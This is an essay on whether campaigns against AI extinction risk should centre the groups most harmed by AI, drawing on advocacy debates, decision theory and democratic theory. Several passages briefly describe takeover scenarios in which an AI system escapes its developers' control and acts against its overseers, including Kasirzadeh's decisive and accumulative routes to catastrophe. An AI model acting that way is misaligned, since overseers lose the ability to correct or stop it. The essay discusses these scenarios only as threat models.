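# AI extinction risk and the case for centring the most affected groups in advocacy

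## The dispute and its terms

Many justice movements hold that the people a problem harms most should have a special place in the campaign against it. Organisers in the United States often phrase this as "center the most impacted". Campaigners against extinction risk from AI, the chance that advanced AI kills all humans, can reply that a threat to everyone has no most affected group, an answer few other campaigners could give. The disagreement affects who leads these campaigns, what they demand and whose troubles they talk about.

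Both positions appeared on one web page in the spring of 2026. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the reporter Celia Ford argued that people in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe, had talked mostly to each other and needed a far broader base. Ford described a protest in San Francisco that March against the race between AI companies. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended, mostly men and nearly all white. Ford cited the organisers' maxim and listed people who feel the effects of AI most directly but are mostly missing from the field: first-generation college graduates struggling to find work, women humiliated by sexual deepfakes, and content moderators in Nairobi who look at traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour.

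Two of the people Ford interviewed defended the maxim, for different reasons. Alex McCoy told Ford that it was not "virtue signaling", because the most affected "are the people that are going to fight the hardest". McCoy works within the field, building left-wing support for Humans First, an advocacy group that, according to the Miami Herald, began as a spin-off from the Center for AI Safety and has a former Tea Party leader as its chair. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and co-founded a programme for people who make videos about AI safety, argued that outsiders do not know what a group needs, and that a solution they design without its members will not benefit them. "How do you know how I feel?" Singh asked. McCoy's prediction would fail if the most affected people turned out to be too poor, too busy or too frightened to campaign. Singh's argument would still hold in that case, but it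 would be weaker if outsiders could learn what a group needs by asking.

Organisers had already made a fuller case in *Follow the lead of the most impacted*, an entry in Beautiful Trouble's handbook for activists. Like Singh, it argues that people on the receiving end of an injustice know best which solutions would work. It also argues that these people have the largest stake, meaning how much a person stands to gain or lose from a decision. They have to live with whatever the campaign brings about, so they gain most if it wins and lose most if it blunders. The entry calls the principle "good ethics and good politics" and illustrates it with the 2016 protests at Standing Rock, North Dakota, where Native people led the resistance to an oil pipeline that threatened their land and water. The people most affected were easy to identify in that case because they lived along the pipeline's route.

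A reader commenting under Ford's article at Transformer objected that centring the most affected "doesn't make sense as a response to an extinction threat", because such a threat "maximally impacts everyone". The reader extended this argument to unemployment. Ford had cited a United Nations report on how unevenly automation would affect women and men, and the reader replied that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would take everyone's job regardless of race or sex.

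The same comment also contained an objection about scope: graduate unemployment is a problem for AI governance, the wider work of deciding how societies regulate and use AI, so AI safety advocates have no particular reason to give the unemployed more representation. This objection does not depend on extinction affecting everyone, and a person could accept either objection and reject the other.

Effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good through quantitative reasoning, had already argued over this idea around 2022. One of them suggested that AI safety got so little attention because the harms of AI fall overwhelmingly on underprivileged people, who are less able to raise an alarm. Another replied that they had never seen anyone argue that AI risk affects the underprivileged most, and that people who argue for AI risk stress that an AI takeover would be a catastrophe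 for all of humanity. The first writer answered that every transformative technology so far had hit people harder the lower they stood in society.

### Extinction risk and present harms

Extinction risk from AI is narrower than AI risk in general. A disaster that killed a billion people and left the rest alive would not count, and neither would a permanent dictatorship built on AI surveillance, although writers on "existential risk" often include outcomes of that kind. In the usual scenario, a company builds a system far more capable than people and loses control of it, the system acts against its overseers, and nobody can stop it. Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* (2026) quotes a protester in London who said experts warn that within a year or two AI might go straight past the human level to something much stronger, which could do "really crazy things" if it did not share human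 values. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that places extinction beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, without mentioning any group of victims. It was signed by the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Estimates of the probability of extinction are personal judgements and vary a good deal. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put it above 10% within a decade, a figure that IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) connected with a protest outside Downing Street.

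Present harms are the damage AI systems already do. They include the deepfakes and moderation work in Ford's article, wrongful arrests that follow from biased algorithms, lost jobs, and the strain that data centres put on the places around them. Most of these are distributional harms, which fall more heavily on some groups than on others. For example, Ford's figures show that occupations dominated by women are almost twice as likely to have high potential for automation as those dominated by men, though the reader objected that the underlying data leave out the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. "Present" is a little loose, since potential for automation is a forecast and some of the disputed data centres do not exist yet. Unlike with extinction, a campaigner can point to particular people who suffer these harms, or soon will, while others do not.

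The best-known group campaigning on extinction risk is PauseAI, which wants a halt to the development of the most advanced systems. Its UK director, Joseph Miller, told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that only two people took part in its first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. In September 2026 tens of thousands signed up within days, after news of AI agents hacking companies and of the 10% estimate. On 21 November the group marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Anadolu Agency reported hundreds of marchers, and CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* (2026) reported about a thousand, most of them young. Smaller groups such as Stop AI work on the same threat. PauseAI's American branch calls itself a big tent. One of its organisers, Felix de Simone, told Transformer's *Will AI safety become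 a mass movement?* (2025) that it welcomes people worried about AI for any reason, if they agree with its proposed solutions.

Campaigns on present harms are more scattered. Screenwriters have struck over AI clauses in their contracts, and residents fight individual data centres. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, published a joint statement against the Trump administration's AI action plan from a coalition that includes a teachers' union and the Action Center on Race and the Economy. In Britain, Pull the Plug led a march through London on 5 December 2026, two weeks after PauseAI's march and from the same starting point. Hundreds came, according to *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (2026), a report in the left-wing newspaper Socialist Worker. Thirty-five came by coach from north Devon, where a company plans to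 build a huge data centre near Great Torrington. A speaker from the campaign group Nijjor Manush described another planned for Brick Lane, in an east London borough with a severe housing shortage.

The two kinds of campaign overlap. In February 2026, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug organised a march of around 300 people past the London offices of AI companies. PauseAI UK's own history, *One year of PauseAI UK*, counts the march as a success of coalition building. That September, a Pull the Plug protester interrupted a technology event in London. She spoke of a 10% chance that AI destroys everyone and, in the next sentence, of data centres and drought, according to Anadolu Agency's *Londra'daki yapay zeka etkinliğinde "yapay zeka insanlardan çalıyor" eylemi* (2026). Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, which calls for an American walkout in October 2026, lists nurses, racial-justice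 organisers and the extinction-risk group Stop the AI Race as partners. Some writers want the campaigns to become a single movement. NationofChange's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025) urged campaigners to link wrongful arrests to insiders' warnings about the survival of humanity.

### Three senses of centring

People who tell a campaign to centre a group may be asking for different things. They may want the campaign's demands to governments and companies to put the group's needs first. They may want members of the group to lead the campaign, making the decisions or at least sharing in them. Or they may want the campaign's message to tell the group's stories and present its members as the people in danger.

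Beautiful Trouble's version is about leadership. It tells activists from outside a community to "take direction and leadership from those most affected", and hardly discusses what the demands should be. The City of Seattle's *Principles*, the working rules of its race and social justice programme, cover leadership and something closer to demands. Officials promise to write policies and make decisions together with the people whom racism affects most, and to direct money to those who need it most.

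A campaign can centre affected groups in one sense but not in others, and Pull the Plug centres them in its message. In *Let People Control AI*, its call for the December march, the group writes that marginalised people feel the effects of AI "much more harshly" and singles out women, racialised people and trans people. Its main demand, however, is for binding citizens' assemblies, in which juries of ordinary people hear from experts and then decide what AI may do. This demand gives no special seat to any of the groups the message names. The founders describe themselves simply as "a small group of ordinary people". The sign-up form, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, let marchers choose a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc, but joining a bloc did not give them a share in running the campaign.

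Ford's article moves between all three senses. The complaint that the most affected people are the least represented in AI safety is about who belongs to the field and speaks for it. Ford also suggests that women are scarce there partly because the field gives low priority to near-term social and economic concerns, which is a point about priorities and so about demands. McCoy told Ford that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. His point is at least partly about the message, since he regards these as "symptoms" of one disease, the unaccountable power of a few investors and executives.

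The reasons for centring affected groups do not support every sense of the term equally. If outsiders cannot know what content moderators need, that is a reason to include moderators in the campaign's decisions, but a much weaker reason to feature them in its publicity. McCoy's reason is that centring can attract people who will fight hard. For that purpose, the campaign has to ask for something those people want, and it may matter less who chairs the meetings.

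### The argument from universality

The reader's objection is short, and one of its steps is unstated. Written out in full, the argument from universality runs:

1. Extinction would affect everyone equally.
2. Only an unequal effect justifies centring a group.
3. So a campaign against extinction should not centre any group.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The reader asserted the premise about equal effect outright, and the word "maximally" indicates why it seems obvious to many people. Someone who dies loses everything they still had, nobody can lose more than that, and in an extinction everybody dies. Extinction risk is by definition a universal risk, meaning one whose worst outcome would fall on every person. The reader's extension to unemployment is different because it depends on a forecast that AI will take every job.

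The unstated premise, the one about justification, is that an unequal effect is the only reason for centring a group. This is stronger than the maxim, which requires only that an unequal effect be *a* reason. An organiser could follow the maxim in every campaign against a pipeline or a biased algorithm and still reject the premise. The premise is easy to assume because the maxim's phrase "most impacted" seems to presuppose that some people are hit harder than others, and picking out a group looks arbitrary when nobody is.

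The conclusion covers demands, leadership and message, though a more cautious defender could limit it to one of them. It applies only to campaigns against extinction, so someone who accepts it can still hold that moderators in Nairobi should lead a campaign about content moderation. It is also independent of the strategic worry that a broad movement would lose sight of extinction. That worry is a prediction about coalitions, and it could be right even if the argument from universality is wrong. The argument depends on whether the risk of extinction, as distinct from the outcome, falls equally on everyone, and on what being affected by a decision entitles a person to.

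## Does extinction risk fall equally on everyone?

Everyone dies in an extinction, so to that extent the first premise of the argument from universality is true by definition. But people with the same chance of dying can still differ in how much life they would lose, what AI does to them beforehand, what they stand to gain if AI goes well, and what they would have to give up to stop it. As extinction becomes more likely, some of these differences matter less and at least one matters more.

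### Shared and separate risks

The premise looks strongest when one compares extinction with ordinary dangers. If 1,000 people each face an independent 1% risk of death, ten die on average, the toll almost always lies between four and sixteen, and the chance that everyone survives is about 1 in 23,000. If they instead share a single 1% risk of all dying together, the average toll is still ten and each person's risk is still 1%, but there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everybody does. Extinction is like this shared risk because everyone meets the same fate, whereas dangerous work is like the separate risks, which almost always kill some people and spare others.

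Decision theorists have studied whether a society should prefer one pattern to the other. In *Equity and Public Risk*, Keeney (1980) proved that anyone who prefers to spread the risk of death evenly, and who judges policies by the number of deaths, must be "risk prone" about that number, which means preferring a gamble on the toll to a certain toll with the same average. For example, if one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe, exactly one person dies. If each has an independent 50% chance of dying instead, the risk is fair, but the toll may be zero, one or two. Someone who prefers the fair arrangement therefore accepts a chance of two deaths. Keeney also defined an aversion to catastrophes and showed that it conflicts with equity of risk.

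Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) pointed out in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that this proof assumes independent risks. In an extinction, everyone's risks are linked. In their example, one person has a 1/2 chance of dying and another a 1/4 chance. The chance that both die can be anything from zero to 1/4, depending only on how the two risks are linked, while the expected number of deaths stays at 3/4. They proved that for two people with fixed individual risks, more correlation always means a more catastrophic toll. Extinction is therefore an extreme case on both of Keeney's measures, because everyone has the same chance of dying and the possible toll is as large as it can be.

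A person can fear extinction because of how many people would die without caring how the risk is distributed, and this attitude seems common. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a population with independent risks that add up to one expected death, and reported that most people leaned towards avoiding catastrophe rather than equity.

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, a working paper that became an article in the Journal of Political Economy in 2010, asked how an evaluator who dislikes inequality should rank risky policies. Fleurbaey imposed three conditions:

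1. If one policy turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, it is at least as good.
2. If everyone will be equally well off whatever happens, the evaluator should go by their expected well-being, as a single person taking the risk would.
3. Where there is no risk, a situation that is better for everyone is better.

Fleurbaey proved that an evaluator who accepts all three must rank policies as follows. For each possible outcome, the evaluator finds the level of well-being that, if everybody had it, would be just as good as that outcome's distribution. The evaluator then averages these levels, weighting each by the probability of its outcome, and prefers the policy with the higher average.

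Suppose, for illustration, that survival is worth 100 and death 0, and that the evaluator expresses a dislike of inequality by averaging the square roots of the two people's values and squaring the result. If one of them dies, the average of 10 and 0 is 5, so the outcome is as good as both people having 25. A hazard that is certain to kill exactly one of them causes a loss of 75. If each faces an independent 50% risk, the expected loss is 62.5. If there is a 50% chance that both die and a 50% chance that neither does, the expected loss is 50. All three hazards have one expected death. Fleurbaey derived the same order in general terms, finding that when the expected toll is equal, a hazard that strikes everyone or no one is the least bad because it leaves no inequality.

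The result gives the argument from universality some support, since a shared death does not divide people into victims and survivors. But it does not make extinction a lesser evil. Fleurbaey thinks the wish to avoid catastrophe whatever it takes appeals to people mainly because they imagine that a disaster to one generation would endanger the next, and with extinction that fear is correct. The model can include future generations, but its population is fixed, so it does not address whether they will exist.

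### Years of life

The condition about equal risk applies only if people are equally well off in every outcome, and dying at the same time does not make them so. If a 20-year-old and a 75-year-old die on the same day, the younger person has had 55 fewer years of life. If the 20-year-old had 60 years left and the 75-year-old had 10, the younger person also loses six times as many years.

It is debatable how well the number of years lost measures the harm of dying. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) describes a "full cup" view, on which dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. Extinction would then be far worse for the young than for the old. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because old people often do. In one study of hospital patients aged eighty and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month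 of a remaining year for excellent health. So an old person's loss may be small in years and still matter a great deal to that person.

Even with this qualification, extinction itself would arguably hurt young people most. Few campaigners who talk about centring the most affected groups mean young people. Ford's list, for example, consists of people who suffer present harms.

### Present harms and the probability of extinction

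Whether those harms make anyone "most affected" by AI depends partly on arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance of extinction, *V* the life-years a person has left, and *h* the person's other expected losses from AI, converted into life-years. The expected loss is then

*L* = *p* × *V* + *h*.

In an example with invented numbers, the members of two groups have fifty years left to live on average. The value of *h* is 1 in the more exposed group, because its members are more likely to lose work, suffer abuse or face a wrongful arrest, and 0.1 in the less exposed group.

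| Chance of extinction | Loss, more exposed group | Loss, less exposed group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 6.0 | 5.1 | 1.18 |
| 20% | 11.0 | 10.1 | 1.09 |

If the chance of extinction is 1%, present harms make up two-thirds of the more exposed group's loss, and its members have two and a half times as much at stake as the others. At 20%, the shared risk far outweighs present harms, and the two groups are in almost the same position. The premise that AI's dangers fall equally is therefore roughly true only for someone who thinks extinction is likely. Two campaigners with the same view of justice could disagree about whether there is a most affected group because only one accepts the Anthropic researcher's estimate of more than 10%.

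The absolute gap between the groups, however, is 0.9 life-years in every row. Ending the present harms would help the more exposed group just as much if extinction risk were 20% as if it were 1%. The ratio is relevant to who counts as most affected overall, but it is a poor guide to whether the smaller problem is worth fixing.

A defender of universality could also leave out *h*. A campaign against extinction tries to lower *p*, and each percentage point it removes saves half a life-year per person in both groups. The premise then holds at any value of *p*, provided the groups have the same number of years left, but it applies only to extinction. Whether it settles who is most affected depends on whether the problem is extinction or AI in general, and the two sides disagree about that.

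Group averages also hide extreme cases. Some campaigners say that present harms are already existential for the people who suffer them, and this is literally true for anyone who dies because of an AI system's error. That person loses all fifty years, which is more than the expected loss at any *p* below 100%.

As extinction becomes more likely, the relative gap in expected losses between young and old grows, whereas the gap due to present harms shrinks. If the 20-year-old and the 75-year-old both have an *h* of 0.1, their expected losses at a 1% chance of extinction are 0.7 and 0.2 life-years, a ratio of 3.5. At a 20% chance, they are 12.1 and 2.1, a ratio of nearly six.

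### Harm on the way to extinction

The formula treats extinction and the other harms as separate quantities, but those harms might themselves lead to extinction. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or any other unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects. On the *decisive* route, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system escaping control. The standard example is a machine told to make paperclips that turns all available resources, including people, into paperclips. On the *accumulative* route, many smaller disruptions build up and interact, weakening economies, governments and public trust until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

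Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and AI systems single some people out for discriminatory scrutiny. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. After years of deepfakes, people no longer trust official information, which makes recovery harder, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

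Almost everything that happens before the blackout in this story affects people unequally. Some lose their jobs or attract police attention, while others grow rich. Even if the catastrophe later reached everyone, some people would already have suffered from its causes for years. On the decisive route, that period may be short or absent.

The argument at Transformer reflects the same division. Ford wrote that loss of control over AI is a natural extension of concentrated power and lost jobs. The reader disagreed, because in a loss-of-control scenario an AI acts against its overseers. The reader was describing the decisive route, while Ford's account is closer to the accumulative one.

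Kasirzadeh considers the objection to the accumulative route that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could spread across the globe, but not why it would kill everyone. Kasirzadeh's case does not require extinction, since an unrecoverable decline also counts as an existential catastrophe, but the argument from universality is about extinction. The scenario is a thought experiment with no probability attached, and Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations to develop the idea.

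If the accumulative route is real, reducing unequal harms would lower *p*, which gives extinction campaigners a practical reason to care about them. Kasirzadeh concludes that researchers should stop treating social and existential risks as separate subjects, and proposes a network of bodies to monitor damage building up in particular sectors. People who lose work or face wrongful suspicion early on would often be the first to notice such damage, so they would be worth consulting even if everyone eventually shared the same fate.

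A disaster could also stop short of extinction. An engineered disease might kill most people, and a person's chance of surviving would probably depend on their health, money and where they lived. Nobody can tell in advance how many people an AI catastrophe would kill, and campaigners intend their proposals to prevent both extinction and disasters that some people would survive.

### The dispute about jobs

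Ford had cited a report from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, and the reader replied that AI will take everyone's job. According to the report, about 29% of occupations dominated by women are exposed to generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, compared with 16% of those dominated by men. Exposure means that the AI could take over or change some of an occupation's tasks. Ford's "almost twice as likely" matches these figures, which cover any degree of exposure. In the highest categories of exposure, where the risk of automation is high, the figures are 16% and 3%, a roughly fivefold gap.

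Women are more exposed because they hold many of the jobs with routine tasks that are easy to put into rules, such as payroll, reception and secretarial work. Men hold more of the jobs in construction and the manual trades. However, People Matters' *Women face higher risks from Gen AI in the workplace, ILO report* puts exposure in mixed occupations at 28%, almost the same as in occupations dominated by women. Mixed occupations make up 61% of those analysed. The highly exposed jobs that men dominate are mostly in software.

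Exposure also rises with a country's wealth. The ILO estimates that 41% of jobs are exposed in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones, and more than 40% of women's employment is exposed in Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the Philippines. By this measure, an office worker in Zurich is more affected than a farm worker in a poor country, though most organisers who use the maxim don't have the office worker in mind. Exposure also omits a lot, including whether someone who loses a job has savings or unemployment insurance.

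In the comment at Transformer, the reader called it "ridiculous" to claim that more than 70% of jobs are not exposed. The claim matches an index that the ILO published in 2025, in which a quarter of the world's employment fell in exposed occupations. According to *Generative AI and jobs*, researchers built the index by drawing 2,861 tasks from the Polish classification of occupations, asking 1,640 working people how far AI could automate them, and comparing the answers with the views of a smaller group of international experts. The index records what people thought generative AI could do to existing tasks and does not forecast superintelligence. The tools have also improved a good deal since then. The ILO expects the most widespread effect to be on the quality of jobs, through heavier workloads and closer monitoring, rather than on their number. It could be right about the next few years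 even if the reader is right about the eventual outcome.

The reader is also right that the data omit four rich countries. But according to OHS Reps' *ILO REPORT*, the brief covers 84 countries, and women are more exposed than men in 88% of the countries analysed. Exposure is highest in rich countries, so adding these four would be more likely to confirm the pattern than to reverse it.

Even if AI took every job, the losses would be unequal, because people would lose their jobs at different times and with different means of support. A payroll clerk replaced five years before a surgeon would go without wages for those five years, perhaps before any government had arranged to support people without work. Someone who owns shares in AI companies would still have investment income after losing their salary. Mass unemployment would leave some people better off than others, whereas extinction would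 leave no survivors, so the argument that everyone loses equally is much weaker for jobs than for death.

### Benefits and power

When AI benefits some people more than others, the same extinction risk can be worth taking for one person and not for another. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction and everyone has fifty years left, so that each person loses five life-years in expectation. If extinction is avoided, an investor gains wealth and medical care worth ten life-years, and a cleaner gains the equivalent of two. With a 90% chance of receiving them, these gains are worth 9 and 1.8 life-years in expectation, which leaves the investor four life-years ahead and the cleaner 3.2 behind.

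Nobody knows how the real benefits of advanced AI would be distributed. Bostrom expects people whose lives are hard to gain most from a future of abundance, but he also notes that the country that leads in AI, and the individuals who take part in a successful launch, might gain disproportionately. Marie-Therese Png, who studied AI governance at the Oxford Internet Institute, worked on what she called the "stratification of risk". In a Future of Life Institute profile, she said she wanted the benefits of advanced AI to be widely shared so that it would not lock in existing global imbalances of power. Sharing them widely would also make the bet much better for the cleaner.

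People also differ in how much they can do about the danger. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, aged 58, writes that the head of Anthropic has more influence than almost anyone over the race towards superintelligence, and so over Haggstrom's chances of reaching 65. Png thought it might be problematic for a small and unrepresentative community to settle questions about where civilisation is heading. Other people have imposed the risk on those who are powerless, though being powerless does not shorten anyone's life expectancy.

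This inequality, however, is between a few executives, investors and officials and nearly everybody else. A campaign can object to it on behalf of the whole public without singling out a disadvantaged group. The proportionality principle holds that people with more at stake should have more say, but whether that is right is a separate moral question.

### Who would pay for a pause

The halt that extinction campaigners usually demand would be worse for some people than for others. Bostrom argues this on health grounds. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that remained under control might cure the diseases that kill most of them, and even ageing. In Bostrom's simplest model, people have forty years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching it at once then raises average life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is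 the chance that it kills everyone, so *x* must be below about 97%. In more realistic versions of the model, a pause of months or a few years is often better.

Bostrom points out that averages hide a conflict between people with different risks of dying soon. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a five-year pause cuts the chance of extinction from 20% to 10%. An old or sick person has a 10% chance of dying in any given year, and a healthy young person has a 0.1% chance. Without the pause, each has an 80% chance of living to see AI succeed. With it, the healthy young person's chance rises to about 90%, while the old or sick person's falls to 53% because they may well die during the wait. On self-interest alone, the healthy young person should join PauseAI and the old or sick person should oppose it.

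Bostrom argues that the poor, like the old and the sick, should want AI sooner. They have less to lose from a gamble and, on average, fewer years left to live than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations. A government that gave extra weight to the worst-off would therefore have a reason to hurry. If Bostrom is right, extinction campaigns that put the interests of these groups first might have to drop their demand for a pause.

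There are several reasons to doubt that it would. The calculation assumes that superintelligence would deliver its cures quickly, which is as speculative as the danger, and that they would reach the people who need them most. Bostrom's paper leaves out most questions about how the benefits would be distributed. The calculation also counts only people now alive. A reply to critics under the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* presents this as one possible component of a moral view, not the correct stance all things considered. Haggstrom describes speeding up AI in present circumstances as "abhorrent". Narrow self-interest is also a poor guide to what people want. Bostrom acknowledges that an old person with a beloved grandchild may well prefer to wait.

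A pause would also have effects that the mortality figures don't include. Bostrom warns that it could cause a recession, or push AI work into the military if governments exempted national security. But a payroll clerk whose job would have been taken by the next generation of AI might keep it for a few more years. How much a pause would harm the sick also depends on which AI work stops. Bostrom thinks that effective treatments for ageing, if they came from less advanced AI or ordinary medical research, would be a reason to wait considerably longer for superintelligence. A pause that exempted medical AI would therefore do much less harm to people who don't have long to live.

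## What being affected entitles people to

The argument from universality also depends on the unstated premise that only an unequal effect justifies centring a group. Organisers give at least five reasons for centring people: they have more at stake, know more about the problem, will fight harder, have been shut out in the past, or are owed repair. Only the first depends on comparing how badly the problem would hurt different people. If any of the others holds when everyone faces the same death, the premise is false.

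### A say for everyone affected

*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea that people should have a say in what affects them to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the idea a modern form in 1970, when he wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Dahl saw a difficulty with this almost at once. A friend in Latin America had suggested, half seriously, that people there should vote in United States elections because those elections had profound consequences for them.

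The philosopher Robert Goodin accepted that kind of implication. According to Fung and Gray, Goodin's influential 2007 article concluded that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might possibly affect them. In the later chapter *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin explains that people once had good reason to vote only with their neighbours, because neighbours dealt with each other often, on many matters and with serious consequences. Now that people who live far apart can affect each other just as strongly, Goodin thinks distance is a poor guide to who should vote.

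Two objections to Goodin's reading have little force when applied to extinction risk from AI. The first is that it would give the whole world a vote on almost everything, but a company that builds a system capable of killing everyone makes a decision that does affect everyone. The second comes from *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, which calls the reading the only coherent one but objects that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose, drawing the boundaries of an electorate. With extinction risk, there is no boundary to draw because everyone is affected.

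The all-affected principle leaves open how much say each person should have. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), proposed the proportionality principle: "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." They measure a stake by what the decision would do to a person's interests, so feeling strongly about it does not increase the stake. Equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as in a general election. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes let people with little at stake overrule people with a lot at stake. Suppose a proposal would lower one person's well-being by ten units and raise that of two others by three units each. It passes by two votes to one if everyone's vote counts equally, and fails by ten to six if votes are weighted by stake.

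Brighouse and Fleurbaey proved that weighted voting can also favour the worst-off. Their method replaces each person's well-being *I* with *f*(*I*), where *f* rises more slowly the better off a person already is. Someone's weight in a choice between options *x* and *y* is the size of the difference between *f*(*I*(*x*)) and *f*(*I*(*y*)), so the same gain carries more weight when it goes to someone worse off. If everyone votes in their own interest, the weighted majority always picks the option with the higher total of *f*.

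Applied literally to extinction, the formula gives the most say to the people with the longest and best lives ahead of them, which is not what organisers intend. Suppose *f* is the square root, one person's remaining life is worth 100, and another's, which will be shorter or harder, is worth 25. Extinction would reduce both to zero, so their weights are 10 and 5, and the worse-off person gets half as much say. No choice of *f* puts the worse-off person ahead, because *f* always rises with well-being. However, Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer the principle only as a guideline, and expect stakes in the most basic political questions to be roughly equal.

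Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, reject the special weighting for the worst-off. They think a person's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects that person, whatever votes they have on other matters. But both pairs of philosophers would measure stakes one decision at a time. This matters to a campaign because its decisions affect people unequally, even if everyone has a similar stake in whether humanity survives. A cancer patient has much more at stake than a healthy person in whether a pause should exempt medical AI, and a payroll clerk has more at stake than a plumber in whether to demand support for workers who lose their jobs.

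### Shares of the stake and shares of the seats

If everyone's stake really is equal, though, the proportionality principle implies an equal say for all eight billion people. The reader at Transformer took equal stakes as a reason not to centre anyone, and they do count against giving any group more than its share. But they don't justify a movement in which a small number of rather similar people do most of the talking.

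Dividing a group's share of the seats by its share of the total stake measures the gap. A group with half the stake and a fifth of the seats has 40% of its proportional share (0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4).

Good figures on who works in AI safety are scarce. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety* reports on a Stanford workshop where Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at UCLA, described the field's close ties to effective altruism and two neighbouring movements. The report discusses the field's homogeneity but gives no numbers. In a 2020 survey of effective altruists by the research group Rethink Priorities, 71% of respondents were men and 76% were white. Women therefore made up at most 29% of respondents, although they are about half of humanity.

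The size of the racial imbalance depends on the population used for comparison. In the survey, 24% of respondents were not white. That is about 0.6 of the US share, since about 40% of Americans are Hispanic or not white. It is 0.3 of the global share if 80% of the world's people are not white, which is probably an underestimate. The imbalance between countries is likely to be large too, because many of the best-known organisations are in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. India has more than a sixth of the world's people, so a proportional field would have at least 160 Indians in every thousand members.

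These ratios are rough because the survey is six years old, people chose whether to answer it, and many effective altruists do not work on AI. Ford described the 2026 San Francisco protest as mostly male and nearly all white, which fits the same pattern, but that was only one protest.

Disability is another gap, and campaigners seldom mention it. *We Have to Include Everyone* (Wells-Jensen and Beard, 2023) cites an estimate that a fifth of the world's people are disabled, and reports that disabled candidates earn only 2% of doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The two figures may cover different populations, but at face value, disabled people's share of doctorates is a tenth of their share of the population in the disciplines from which AI safety recruits many of its researchers.

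### Campaigners without a mandate

A campaigner could reply that none of this arithmetic applies to volunteers. PauseAI passes no laws and doesn't claim that humanity elected it, and people who dislike its demands can ignore them or start another group. Its volunteers therefore have no duty to make their marches demographically balanced.

International charities have long said something similar. *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (Rubenstein 2014) cites a survey of them in which fewer than 10% claimed to speak for poor countries or for organisations based there. Rubenstein agrees that critics should not judge these groups mainly as representatives, and would ask instead whether they misuse their power. Montanaro disagrees, arguing that self-appointed advocates are representatives and can be democratic ones without elections.

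The question about power is a hard test to pass. Rubenstein describes how two advocacy groups, Enough and Global Witness, helped write the section of a 2010 American law that required companies to show that minerals from the Democratic Republic of Congo had not contributed to the conflict there. Nobody had elected these groups, but they had this influence because legislators listened to them. Congolese and American critics warned that mining companies would leave, and Rubenstein concludes that this seems largely to have happened. Congolese civil society organisations estimated that the law significantly hurt between 5 and 12 million miners and dependants, though Enough disputes the critics' account.

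So the volunteers' reply is a good defence of a march, but a weaker one of campaigners who help to draft a law. Brighouse and Fleurbaey draw a similar line. They allow people unequal influence when it comes from giving good reasons, since the audience still makes up its own mind. They do not extend this to influence from fame, charisma or the strength of an organisation, and they deny that private associations may ignore democracy just because people join them freely. On their view, other citizens have no complaint against a campaigner who convinces a minister by argument, but they could fairly complain about one who gets the meeting because a celebrated scientist signed the group's letter.

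Universality helps extinction campaigners in one respect. Rubenstein's *International Non-Governmental Organizations, the All-Affected Principle, and Social Justice Organizations* (2024) points out that the all-affected principle also excludes people who are not affected. If only affected people should have a say, a Western charity should often leave decisions about poor countries to local organisations. Campaigners against extinction are not outsiders on that issue, because their own lives are at risk, but they are outsiders when they make demands on behalf of content moderators in Nairobi.

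### Knowledge

Singh argued that outsiders do not know what a group needs. But it is less obvious what a content moderator or a blind person would know about stopping a superintelligent machine.

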